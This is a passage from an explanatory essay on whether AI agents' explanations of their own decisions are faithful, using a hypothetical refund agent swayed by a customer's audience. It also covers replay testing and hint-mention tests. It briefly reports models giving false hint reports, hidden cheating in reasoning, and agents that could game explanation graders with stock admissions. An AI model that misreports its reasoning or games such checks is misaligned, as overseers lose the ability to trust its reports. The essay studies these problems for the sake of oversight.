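| All | 23 | 100% |

The first two causes cover nearly three-quarters of the points, while covering the last 18% takes 20 more entries. Pruning an attribution graph involves a similar trade-off.

A small share of the points can still decide the outcome. Without her audience, the customer would have had 10 points and no refund. Removing any single detail of wording would not have changed the decision, but she would also have been refused the refund if all 20 had been removed. Ranking causes by size and keeping the top few is therefore a poor way to find out what would have changed the outcome.

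Leaving out a cause is different from making a false statement. "The lid was cracked and the order was within the limit, and both counted in her favour" is true but incomplete. "Her audience made no difference" is false. "She got a refund because of the lid and the date" falls in between, because many readers will assume these were the only reasons. The writer of an explanation can avoid this by stating which possible causes have been tested and which have not.

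Barez and colleagues ask for an idealised causal model that leaves out unimportant detail but correctly describes how the important factors led to the decision. Zaman and Srivastava suggest, as a practical standard, that an outside observer should be able to reproduce the decision from the explanation. They acknowledge that an explanation can meet this standard and still leave out a planted hint. In the example, someone who knew only about the lid and the date could correctly guess that this customer would get a refund, but would guess wrong about an otherwise identical customer without an audience.

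Zaman and Srivastava also used a method that trains a model to unlearn one reasoning step at a time and then checks whether its answer changes. They applied it to written reasoning that didn't mention a hint, in cases where the model gave the same answer with and without that reasoning. For the small model Llama-3.2-3B, the answer depended on at least one reasoning step in at least half of these cases. The share was lower for a small Gemma model, although more of its answers changed when the researchers replaced all of the reasoning with three dots. The two tests evidently measure different kinds of dependence, so neither is enough on its own to measure faithfulness.

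### Rewarding explanations

An agent's explanation of itself comes from the same trained network as its decisions. If training rewards explanations that graders like, and the graders can't see the computation, a convincing false explanation gets as much reward as a true one.

Rewarding a model for mentioning hints wouldn't solve this. A refund agent that always wrote "my supervisor's opinion influenced me" would score perfectly on every case where a supervisor's opinion had changed its decision. Zaman and Srivastava warn that hint tests could encourage developers to train for such mentions rather than accurate accounts. The false reports of hints in Mehta's experiment and the hidden cheating that Baker and colleagues observed give this concern some support.

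Other experiments are more encouraging. Zaman and Srivastava cite work by Chua and Evans, in which models trained to reason at greater length acknowledged hints more often. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, which used questions with checkable answers, found that models generally explained their own internals better than other models could. This comparison is a useful test of introspection because another capable model should do just as well if the first were only repeating general knowledge about language models. But success on such questions doesn't show that an agent can say why it chose a refund.

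A developer could grade an agent's explanations by replaying its decisions. Suppose the agent claims that it would have issued the refund even without the remark about the customer's audience. The harness removes the remark and runs the decision 50 times. If the agent issues the refund in only 20 runs, compared with 45 when the remark is present, the claim gets a low score however well the agent argues for it.

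This rewards accurate predictions, which are harder to fake than a pleasant tone, but it covers only the changes the developer tries. An agent could learn to predict the effect of removing a remark without being able to describe the computation behind that effect. Some replays would also have to use kinds of remark that never appeared in training, or the agent might just memorise the right answers.

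### Explanations for one stated question

These limits do not prevent a reviewer from answering a narrow question. Geiger and colleagues argue that when someone wants to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, it is hard to see what more they could ask for than an account that correctly predicts the effects of interventions. A disputed refund is close to such a case, because the shop has the exact input, the model version and a yes/no decision.

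To find out whether the customer's audience made her refund more likely, the shop can compare replays with and without her remark about it. This doesn't require finding the smallest circuit or listing all 23 causes, and the result doesn't depend on which circuit a researcher prefers. If the shop has access to the model's internals, it can also test this by suppressing the features related to her audience.

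A partial explanation is enough for many reviews. A manager deciding whether to reverse a refund, change the instructions or apologise to another customer usually needs to know whether a particular factor made a difference. For this, an account that states its scope and has been tested is more useful than a longer one that nobody can check.

Geiger and colleagues add that people rarely want to understand only one behaviour at a single point in time. A shop owner, for example, also wants to know how the agent will handle complaints it hasn't seen yet, and what it will do after the next update.

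| Question | Suitable test | When the answer may stop holding |
|---|---|---|
| Did the remark make this refund more likely? | Replay this decision with and without it | If the replay differs from the original set-up |
| Does the agent favour customers with large audiences? | Add and remove such remarks in many kinds of complaint | If new complaints differ from the tested ones |
| Does the updated agent still do so? | Repeat both tests on the new version | After any further change to the model or its instructions |

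Someone also has to think of what to test for. The shop could rule out any effect of audience size and never discover that its agent gives more refunds to people who write formal English. Reading the reasoning text, looking for unexpected features and comparing refund rates between groups of customers can suggest other things to test, but they can't show that nothing has been missed.
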